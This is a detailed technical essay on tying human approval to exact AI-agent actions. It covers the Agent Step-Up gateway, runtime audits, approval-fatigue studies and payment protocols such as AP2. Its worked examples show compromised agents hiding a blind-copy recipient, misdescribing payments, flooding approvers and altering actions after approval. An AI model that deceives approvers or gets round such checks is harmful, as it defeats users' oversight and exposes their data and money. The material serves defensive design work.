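A "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first part, because anyone who can write in the chat can send it. A one-time code fails the second, because it doesn't name an action, so the agent can use it for one the user didn't mean to approve. Approving "this session" on the phone has the same weakness.

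The researchers treat everything the agent can reach as compromised, including its tools, the chat, any stored keys and the computer it runs on. A passkey on that computer therefore doesn't count as an independent factor, although it would for an ordinary login. They trust the gateway's machine and the user's phone. They then divide the test into seven properties:

| Property | What it requires |
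|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval |
| Effect binding | The action that runs has the digest that the user's device signed |
| Single use | The approval expires, and it permits at most one execution |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the approval card from the action, apart from a labelled box for the agent's explanation, and different actions always produce different cards |
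| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the user's public key can check what the user's device signed |
| Scope integrity | A grant for similar actions covers only details that the user approved or left open within a limit |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't obtain approval by sending many requests |

The last three go beyond Weng's conditions for consent integrity. But none of the seven requires the card to explain what a shell command will do, the hardest of Weng's conditions to meet.

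### An email with a blind copy, step by step

Suppose the user asks the agent to email a weekly report to their boss. A planted instruction has compromised the agent, so it also blind-copies an outside address. The agent's description of the email is accurate except that it omits the blind copy.

1. The agent sends the proposed call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. It can attach an explanation.
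2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form S, so that the same details always produce the same bytes. For example, it writes email addresses in lower case and turns relative file paths into absolute ones. S includes the tool, its arguments, every recipient, the user, the session and an expiry time, but not the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes the action digest h = SHA-256(S).
4. The gateway's rules tell it to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. The outside address is a new recipient, so the gateway has to ask. It stores the call and gives the agent only an identifier for the request.
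5. The user opens the approval page on their phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows a card roughly like this:

```
Action:        send email
To:            boss@example.test
               collector@example.test
Warning:       2 recipients
Subject:       "Weekly report"
Agent's text:  untrusted, tap to read
```

6. The user should refuse. If they do want the copy and approve, the phone checks a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the passkey signs a response to the challenge

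c = SHA-256(J(v, h, id, n, g))

Here J puts the fields in a fixed format, v is a version label, id identifies the request, n is a nonce, and g is the digest of a grant, if the user chose to allow similar actions.

7. The gateway checks the signature with the user's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent sends the identifier again. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored in step 4. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the digests don't match and nothing runs.

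Unlike the provenance gate's digest, h doesn't cover what the agent has read, so opening another email between steps 7 and 8 doesn't cancel the approval.

The gateway also needs the right public key. If a user has never registered a passkey, a compromised agent might register one of its own and approve its own calls. ASU prevents this by requiring a one-time token, delivered out-of-band, for the first registration.

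A user who ticks "allow similar" creates a grant that covers later calls to the same tool in the same session. The user can let an amount vary up to a cap, or some text vary up to a maximum length, but recipients, accounts and file paths stay fixed. The grant has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. These limits make it narrower than some scopes in Conleash, where a user can allow a whole folder.

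Kodathala and colleagues leave routes around the gateway out of scope, along with a compromised phone.

### A signature doesn't show what the user saw

Passkeys follow WebAuthn, a web standard for signing in with a key held on a device. Its third version was finalized on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. In a normal login, a website sends a random challenge and the device signs data that contains it. Agent Step-Up (ASU) puts a commitment to the action digest into the challenge, so an ordinary passkey can sign an action without special hardware.

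The phone doesn't display the challenge it signs. The user sees only the web page and has to rely on it to show the right action. An attacker who took over the page could show the card for one email while the phone signed the digest of another, much as happened to Bybit's signers. Their hardware wallets had a separate screen, but a passkey on a phone has nothing equivalent.

ASU serves the page from the gateway, which keeps the agent away from it. Even so, Kodathala and colleagues claim only that a valid receipt proves what the user's device signed. Whether the user saw the same action depends on what the page displayed.

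A successful check on the phone is also easy to overinterpret. Gervais, who runs a consultancy, separates several claims that products tend to merge into "human-approved" in *What proof of human presence must mean*, a guest article in the trade press. Three of them matter here:

- User presence means that somebody interacted with the device, typically by touching it. This doesn't establish who they were.
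- User verification means that the device accepted a PIN, a password or a biometric. The website learns that the check succeeded, but not necessarily which kind it was.
- Consent to an action means that the person decided to allow this particular action. Neither of the other two establishes this.

ASU requires user verification, so a touch alone isn't enough. In the blind-copy example, verification is good evidence that the phone's owner approved the email, but the owner may not have noticed the second address.

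Gervais notes that NIST's guidelines require a deliberate step, such as tapping a button, when a phone authenticates someone by face. The camera can capture a face during ordinary use, so a match alone doesn't always show that the person meant to authenticate. Even the deliberate step shows only an intention to authenticate. Gervais also recommends that records distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action that ran under an earlier permission. That distinction would matter for ASU's grants, because later emails can go out without the user touching the phone.

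### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. In the model, the attacker controls the agent, sees every signature and can send the gateway any message. The researchers checked 53 statements, and all came out as expected. Tamarin proved some of them for ASU, and for others it found the attacks it should find on weaker designs.

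The main result is that if a call runs under an approval, the user approved that call beforehand. It rests on three assumptions:

- The user decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register their first passkey.
- The approval page shows the card that matches the challenge.

Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers removed one of these. Without the first, for instance, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting a payment of 500 to an attacker. The user approves the payment described, but the passkey signs the payment to the attacker.

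Much of the practical uncertainty lies in the assumptions, the first of which is a claim about human attention. The proof that an approval works only once doesn't depend on any of them. All the proofs apply to a simplified model, not to the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, and the model leaves out any text that a grant allows to vary.

### How ten runtimes handle approval

An agent runtime is the software that passes text to the model, carries out its tool calls and, if the developer wants this, pauses for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them. They ran tests on nine, using a stand-in for the language model so that the results didn't depend on a model's choices, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two runtimes have two approval mechanisms each, so the results fill twelve rows. Many cells in those rows are judgements from reading code or documentation,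 and the researchers left these out of their counts:

| Property | Rows measured | Passed | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect binding | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Single use | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Flood resistance | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

To pass the binding test, a runtime had to stop two kinds of attacker from changing an approved action: one who can resume a paused run, and one who can edit its stored state. The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for code and the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit passed. Google ADK stopped only the first kind of attacker. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's mechanisms failed, although the researchers rate the CrewAI gap as low-severity.

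LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies, a kind of history that Strands Agents tells developers not to trust. The risk depends on who can reach the saved run. If only the developer's own server can resume it, an outsider would have to break into that server first, but an agent with command-line access to the server might already be able to reach the run.

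Five of the seven rows measured for single use passed only partially because the approval had no nonce or expiry of its own. If someone restored the run to an earlier point, the approved action could run a second time. In the two rows that passed fully, every call needs a new approval.

None of the seven rows measured for flooding showed a limit on the number of approval requests. In five runtimes, one model turn produced 20 pending approvals. The researchers also found no runtime that produces a signed approval record an outsider could check, though they based this on their reading of the programming interfaces, not on a test.

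The audit did not measure agent independence. Approval code that runs inside the agent's own process is not independent by the paper's definition, so counting these failures would have added no information.

The audit covers what developers get by default. A careful developer can close several of the gaps, for example by storing each approval with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a run. The audit did not include Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. New releases may already have changed some results, but updates don't always help. Another researcher had reported that Agno allowed changes after approval up to version 3.0.9, and the same test still succeeded on version 3.1.3.

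### When a tool's server asks the question

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's server ask the user for input, a feature called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes. In form mode, the server requests structured information through the client, the program the user is running. In URL mode, it directs the user to an outside web page for sensitive interactions that shouldn't pass through the client. The earlier specification that the tests drew on, Model Context Protocol (2025), has the same two modes.

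A developer could use form mode to ask for approval of a payment. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the Python toolkit passed the server's text to the client unchanged, including invisible characters and wording that imitated trusted labels. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the answer "accept".

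The same toolkit still passed the audit's binding test because the server holds the arguments, so nobody can change them through the client. But the server also writes the question, and the user's answer isn't tied to any particular action. The toolkit therefore gives some protection against outsiders but none against a dishonest server.

A client could escape invisible characters and label the text as coming from the server, but it couldn't produce a trusted rendering of the payment without knowing what the server was going to do. URL mode keeps sensitive information away from the client, but the server chooses the page, so the user presumably still has to trust the server's description. The researchers present all this as an observation about form mode, which the specification does not intend for sensitive interactions.

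### What the trusted card changed

To compare designs, Kodathala and colleagues ran one gateway in nine configurations that differed in which protections they left out. They used 28 scripted scenarios, with 27,108 trials in total, and 609 pairs of user tasks and planted instructions from AgentDojo. Mock services recorded which actions ran. No people took part, and most of the approvers were simple programs with assumed habits, such as overlooking a slightly changed email address 20% of the time.

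Four of the scripted attacks took place after the approval, for example by replacing the arguments or using the approval twice. They succeeded every time against an approval that named only the run or session, and never against ASU. Binding is designed to prevent these attacks, so the result mainly confirms that the software works.

The AgentDojo test looked at what happens when the agent lies. The agent described the action the user was expecting while requesting the attacker's. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

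| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Trusted card | Trusted card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what it sees with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is the paper's main result for the card. The remaining 0.03 all came from actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. But the test's approver compares the whole card with a correct card for the task, which makes it more reliable than any person. The result shows that the card contains the information needed to catch the attacks, but it doesn't measure how often users would catch them. The second row suggests that the card should omit the agent's explanation, which helped only the attacker in this test.

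Another experiment used 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. In the blind-copy example, all 15 models approved the request when they saw only the description, which didn't mention the copy, and refused it when they saw the card.

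The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they had refused none when shown the descriptions. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real reports. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. In real use, other unfamiliar but harmless details might also cause refusals, because a fuller card gives the approver more to question.

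Removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference for these models, which suggests that they relied on the trusted fields when they had them. With the card, they did worst on plausible, plainly visible substitutions, such as a look-alike address, refusing 88% of them.

These results are useful because some products already use a model to review an agent's actions. But a model's approval isn't the user's decision, and an attacker's text can influence it.

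### A phone or the same computer

The researchers also tested whether the phone was necessary by having trusted code show the same card on the agent's own computer, with no second device and no signature. The results matched ASU's in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo test.

The three exceptions came from grants, which this configuration didn't offer. Grants cut the success rate of one attack from 0.20 to 0.00 for the approver that sometimes overlooks details. They raised it from 0.30 to 0.70 for a careless approver, because one careless approval also permitted later actions.

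Kodathala and colleagues report as a negative result that the second device added no measurable benefit. This was because the simulated attacker never took over the computer's display, so the experiment couldn't show the phone's main advantage. A confirmation on the computer has to block the agent's synthetic input, and it gives the user no signature to show anyone later.

A confirmation on the same computer may therefore be enough for an agent that runs in a sandbox and can't control the mouse or keyboard. The argument for confirming on a phone is much stronger when a coding agent has the user's privileges.

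### Flooding the user with requests

A compromised agent can keep sending requests until the user approves one by mistake. To limit this, Agent Step-Up allows only one pending approval card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute from a session, and locks the agent out after three refusals. Against the approver that sometimes overlooks details, flooding succeeded in every trial without these limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with them.

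A rough calculation shows why the limits don't help more. If the approver misses each bad request with probability p, independently of the others, and a lockout follows k refusals, the chance that at least one request gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2, one of the miss rates assumed in the simulation, and k = 3, this is 0.49. A stricter lockout would lower the figure but would also stop an honest agent after fewer refusals. Halving p to 0.1 would lower the figure to 0.27, so making the card easier to check could help about as much as a stricter lockout.

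The gateway could also ask less often. A separate simulation assumed that each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successes in that last group were actions the gateway no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't determine how often a real gateway should ask.

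### How people respond to repeated prompts

The largest human study comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while approving the agent's commands. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

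This is much worse than most of the simulated approvers, and the decline is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That comparison doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

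In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That seems plausible, but people can also reject a safe plan because they want something else, and most permission prompts probably deserve approval.

Approval prompts can fail even without much fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time, in a session too short for much fatigue. Some of the extra actions were fairly benign, however, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88%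 of this group allowed.

Another group in the study first set rules to allow, forbid or be asked each time about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut their prompts from 18 to about 11 on average, but it blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than deciding on every action did. For 114 of the 140 rules, people chose to be asked, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, the result counts against the idea that fewer prompts alone will make people more careful.

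*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested three warnings, each more noticeable than the last, on 303 people doing realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong after a general notice at the start, compared with 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted their work. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact. Technical experts did slightly worse than other users with all three warnings. Participants were judging the agent's work rather than approving single actions, but the low rates suggest that most people miss a deception even when an alert interrupts them.

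A more detailed card may also be more tiring. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the ledger that reduced harmful approvals raised the average score on a standard workload questionnaire from 27.3 to 43.0. Each participant made only 12 decisions, so the study can't show whether people would still read the ledger after 50 decisions.

People who tire of prompts often switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80. It also found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a system shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user prefers. An agent that learned its permissions from past approvals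 could keep allowing actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

None of these studies tested a passkey on a phone. Unlocking a phone takes more effort than pressing Enter, which might make people stop and read, or might make them allow similar actions sooner. According to Gervais, NIST's current guidelines no longer accept login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing them.

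For a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands, the evidence favours automated checks for most of them and phone approval for the few that are hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A phone would be a sensible place for that review, provided the user hasn't already approved dozens of other requests that day.

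## Approvals tied to a payment: European payment rules, AP2 and backchannel approval

Banks had to bind approvals to exact actions long before AI agents could make payments. European law requires a method called dynamic linking, which ties each authentication code to one amount and one payee.

### One altered payment

The rule is Article 5 of an EU regulation from 2018, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. According to the EBA, the European Banking Authority, it applies to remote electronic payments. It has four parts:

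- The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its opening text, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), permits one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods. A bank could, for example, use a message authentication code:

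code = MAC(k, amount, payee, n)

where k is a key that the bank shares with the payer's device and n is a nonce. Suppose the user approves €1,850 to Northgate, and malicious software alters the order on its way to the bank. The bank recomputes the code from the order it receives:

| Order that reaches the bank | Result |
|---|---|
| €1,850 to Northgate | The code matches |
| €2,300 to Northgate | The code doesn't match, so the bank refuses |
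| €1,850 to another account | The code doesn't match, so the bank refuses |
| €1,850 to Northgate, for a different invoice | The code matches |

The last order gets through because the law covers only the amount and the payee. Dynamic linking also doesn't help if the order already contains a fraudster's account when the payer looks at it and the payer doesn't notice. Article 5 also requires payment providers to protect the displayed information, which comes close to making "what you see is what you sign" a legal duty, but it doesn't specify how they must protect it.

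### A payment display in the browser

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) offers one way to protect the display. It extends the passkey standard, WebAuthn, for payments on the web. In its example, a shop charges $5.00 to a customer's card:

1. The shop contacts the customer's bank, which returns a random challenge and the identifiers of the customer's registered passkeys.
2. The shop asks the browser to confirm the payment, and supplies the payee, the amount and the card.
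3. The browser displays these details in its own interface, where a malicious web page can't change them.
4. The customer agrees and uses the passkey. The signature covers the payment details as well as the challenge.
5. The shop forwards the result to the bank, which checks the signature and the details before it authorises the payment.

A bank could instead put the payment details in the challenge of an ordinary passkey login, much as Agent Step-Up does with its action digest. W3C calls this a misuse of the challenge, which exists to stop replay attacks, and objects that WebAuthn has no standard way to display what the challenge contains. With Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser displays the details and includes them in the data to be signed, so the signature, unlike a plain passkey signature, is evidence of what the browser displayed.

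This works well against a dishonest website, but an agent may have more control than a website does. An agent that can only operate web pages couldn't alter the browser's display or supply the customer's fingerprint, but one with command-line access on the same computer might be able to replace the browser.

The standard also has an optional key that never leaves one device. Passkeys can sync between a person's devices, and some people in the payments industry doubt that a synced passkey satisfies rules requiring proof that the payer has a particular device.

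Secure Payment Confirmation is still a draft. W3C (2023) announced the specification's first Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of standardisation, in June 2023. The version of 2 July 2026 is at the same stage and can't advance until two independent browser implementations work together. In March, a Google participant said that a related feature would come out in Chrome, according to minutes from W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026).

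### What AP2's mandates contain

Secure Payment Confirmation assumes that a person is at the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed for purchases by agents, including those made while the user is away. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds of signed document, called mandates:

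| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Authorises | Buying particular goods | Paying for that purchase |
| Main contents | The merchant's signed checkout and a hash of it | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the card or account |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the payment network and the payment processor |

The shared hash links the two, so nobody can use a stolen Payment Mandate for an unrelated purchase. The hash also covers more than dynamic linking does, because changing the goods changes the hash even if the price stays the same.

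The agent drafts the mandates but can't consent for the user. AP2 requires the user to consent through a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model. The trusted surface displays the draft, authenticates the user and obtains a signature. A bank's application, the phone's operating system or a separate part of the shopping application could provide it.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two arrangements for the signing key. In the first, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface holds its key. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, which the agent must not be able to reach or use without the trusted surface. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the signature proves only that the company vouched for the user's consent, which is fairly weak evidence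 if the user later disputes a purchase with that company. AP2 mentions a passkey held directly by the user as a possible future arrangement.

### Buying a rabbit with the user present

One of the documentation's examples is a $150 rabbit. If the user is present to approve the purchase, it proceeds like this:

1. The agent puts the rabbit in a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent chooses a card, drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
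3. The trusted surface displays the purchase. The user agrees and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent gives the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the hash matches its latest checkout.
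6. The payment processor checks the token against the same hash and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the agent changed the price to $450 after step 3, the signatures would no longer match. AP2 notes that when the user is there to approve the final cart, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this process, since the merchant can communicate directly with the trusted surface.

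In the documentation's sample request, the agent writes both the object that defines what the confirmation screen shows and a separate object that contains the mandates. AP2 requires the trusted surface to display the contents of the mandates. A surface that displayed the first object without checking it against the mandates could show the user one purchase while signing another.

### Buying shoes after the user has left

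In another example, the user wants a limited-edition pair of gold trainers and approves limits in advance, which AP2 calls open mandates. The sample mandates allow one pair, from one merchant, for up to $200, within one hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

The agent later finds the trainers at $199. The merchant signs the checkout, and the agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for this exact purchase. It sends them with the user's open mandates, and the other parties check the signatures and the limits. The agent reveals only the limits that apply, so a merchant needn't learn which other shops the user would have accepted.

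By these rules, the following purchases would turn out differently:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| The trainers for $199 from the named merchant | Accepted |
| The trainers for $205 | The credential provider refuses |
| The trainers for $199 from another shop | The credential provider refuses |
| Different shoes for $180 from the named merchant | The merchant should refuse |
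| The trainers for $199, two hours later | Refused as expired |
| The trainers for $199, on another of the user's cards | Accepted, because the sample sets no limit on cards |

The merchant checks the goods, and the credential provider checks the payee and the price. A dishonest merchant could skip its check and sell the wrong shoes, but it couldn't raise the price above $200. If a merchant is unsure whether it can meet the user's conditions, it can ask the user to return and approve the final purchase.

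The agent also drafts the limits that the user signs, so a planted instruction could make it name a fraudulent shop or set a maximum of $2,000. The trusted surface would display these limits accurately, and the user would have to notice the problem. After the user signs, an agent that has come under an attacker's influence can still choose badly within the limits. AP2 allows for this and is designed only to cap the loss.

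Buying the same thing twice is harder to prevent. Under AP2, the agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, which is odd because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. The credential provider, the payment network or the processor may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The documentation's more convincing suggestion is to have ordinary code control the agent's key and check each mandate before signing it.

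### Tests of AP2's reference code

Kodathala and colleagues also tested version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code in their October 2026 paper on Agent Step-Up. They defined twelve classes of attack on approvals, five of which applied to AP2.

The code that checks mandates rejected every binding attack in the tests. It stores the amount as a single whole number, so an attacker can't add a second number that cancels part of it. It identifies payees by merchant ID, so a misleading name doesn't redirect the money. An agent also couldn't use a mandate for a payee or currency other than the one the user had set.

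The other two classes exposed partial weaknesses. The sample approval card shows a name chosen by the merchant, while the mandate relies on the merchant's ID. The card doesn't limit the name's length or handle invisible characters, so two different payees can look the same to the user.

The other weakness concerns budgets. If B is the budget, s is the amount already spent and p is the next payment, AP2's rule is

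s + p ≤ B

With a budget of $1,000, a first payment of $600 passes and a second payment of $600 should fail, because the total would be $1,200. But the reference code doesn't store s, the total spent so far. The developer who integrates the code has to save that total and supply it for each payment. Otherwise, s is zero every time and both payments pass. Agent Step-Up's gateway applies its own limits to the number and total amount of actions over a period.

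Kodathala and colleagues treat these as problems with the sample and with integration, not as flaws in the signed mandates. That seems fair to the protocol, but users see the card and not the merchant ID, and developers often copy samples. Some examples in AP2's own documentation list permitted merchants by name and website but omit the ID that AP2's rules require. Another gives a price limit as 100.50, although the limit is supposed to be a whole number of cents.

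The tests ran locally with placeholder data, so they provide no evidence about any live payment service. Most of the remaining attack classes, such as flooding the user with requests, target features that AP2 leaves to others.

### Sending the request to the user's own device

AP2 specifies what the user signs but not how a request reaches someone who isn't at the screen. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an existing standard for this. With CIBA, an application contacts an identity provider directly, instead of redirecting the user's browser there as in an ordinary login. The provider then sends a request to the user's own device, so the approval doesn't involve the agent's chat window.

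In March 2026, IBM described a design with the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico:

1. An agent on IBM's watsonx.ai platform proposes an action, such as a large transfer.
2. A policy engine checks whether the action needs approval. Routine actions go ahead.
3. For a risky action, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the responsible person a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".
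4. The person reviews the request and approves or rejects it. For the most serious actions, approval requires tapping a YubiKey, a small hardware key.

This prevents the agent from tampering with the answer, provided the agent doesn't control the receiving device. IBM's announcement doesn't specify whether trusted code writes the request from the real transfer, or whether the key's signature covers the amount and the account, so it's unclear whether the answer is also bound to the transfer. "Vendor X" is also only a name, like the one on AP2's sample card.

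IBM says the tap gives clear proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. The tap could be good evidence of this if the system also verified the person and signed the exact transfer, but IBM reports no tests.

### What is available and what is still a plan

Several companies announced related products in late 2026, and the descriptions below are essentially their own claims.

Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) reports that Descope's product uses CIBA for sensitive actions. In its example, an agent finds a flight overnight and holds the fare. In the morning, the customer sees the airline, times and total on their phone and approves. Waiting until morning is sensible if the airline will hold the fare, and the customer will probably consider the request more carefully than they would at 3 a.m.

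Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* covers two products from November. HYPR's AgentPass puts a gateway between a company's agents and their tools and keeps the tools' credentials away from the agents. It also prompts a human supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. On macOS it can redirect and block coding agents' traffic, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what they do. A company that used it only on Windows would therefore lack complete mediation for its coding agents.

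Proof has added its x401 system to ChatGPT's app directory. Participating websites can use it to request evidence of who the user is and what they approved. According to Biometric Update, the agent presents the action to the user, who approves it with a biometric check, and a hardware-protected key signs the approved terms. The value of that signature depends on whether trusted code, rather than the agent, produces the text the user reads.

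Common standards are further behind. FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards for agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Its technology chief, Kaushik, says that AP2 standardises how users give and delegate consent, and Verifiable Intent how others verify that consent as evidence. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes two working groups, one on authentication and one on payments, that are still developing their specifications.

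| | Status by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dynamic linking | Required by the 2018 EU regulation |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Draft standard |
| AP2 v0.2 | Published specification and reference code |
| FIDO's standards for agents | In development |
| CIBA | Existing standard |
| IBM, Auth0 and Yubico's design | Announced, with no published tests |
| Descope Envoy | Announced with launch and design partners |
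| HYPR AgentPass | Available, according to HYPR |
| Proof x401 | In production, according to Proof |

None of these settles who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. AP2 collects evidence for disputes but leaves others to resolve them. Payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that credit card rules currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents, and that long-term trust will need new regulation.

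### Why payments are the easier case

The amount and the payee summarise a payment well. If both are right, the user usually can't lose more than they agreed to, and the money goes to someone they chose. Amounts are also easy to compare and add, so a program can enforce a limit of $200 per purchase or $1,000 in total.

Even payments sometimes need more detail. The airline customer has to see the flight times, and AP2 needs a separate mandate for the goods. Companies may also pay hundreds of people in one batch. European law requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total and the payees, but showing the payer every payee may be impractical, according to a question submitted to the EBA.

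An approval for a file transfer can show the file and the recipient, much as a payment approval shows the amount and the payee, but the harm depends on the file's contents, as with the report.csv that turned out to contain the full invoice rows. There is also no obvious way to limit the loss in advance, because one page of a contract can do more damage than a thousand photographs. Disclosure is also harder to reverse than a payment, which a cardholder can often dispute, because a recipient can't be made to forget what they have read.

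Code changes are even harder to summarize for approval. An approval card could show the project's name and the number of changed lines, but a single line can switch off a password check. An action digest would bind the approval to that exact change, but it wouldn't help the user understand it.

AP2's documentation suggests that its mandates could eventually cover actions other than payments. Anyone who adds a new kind of limit has to supply a procedure for checking it. A price limit can be checked with a single comparison, but there is no general procedure for checking a limit such as "don't weaken the program's security", so somebody has to read the code.
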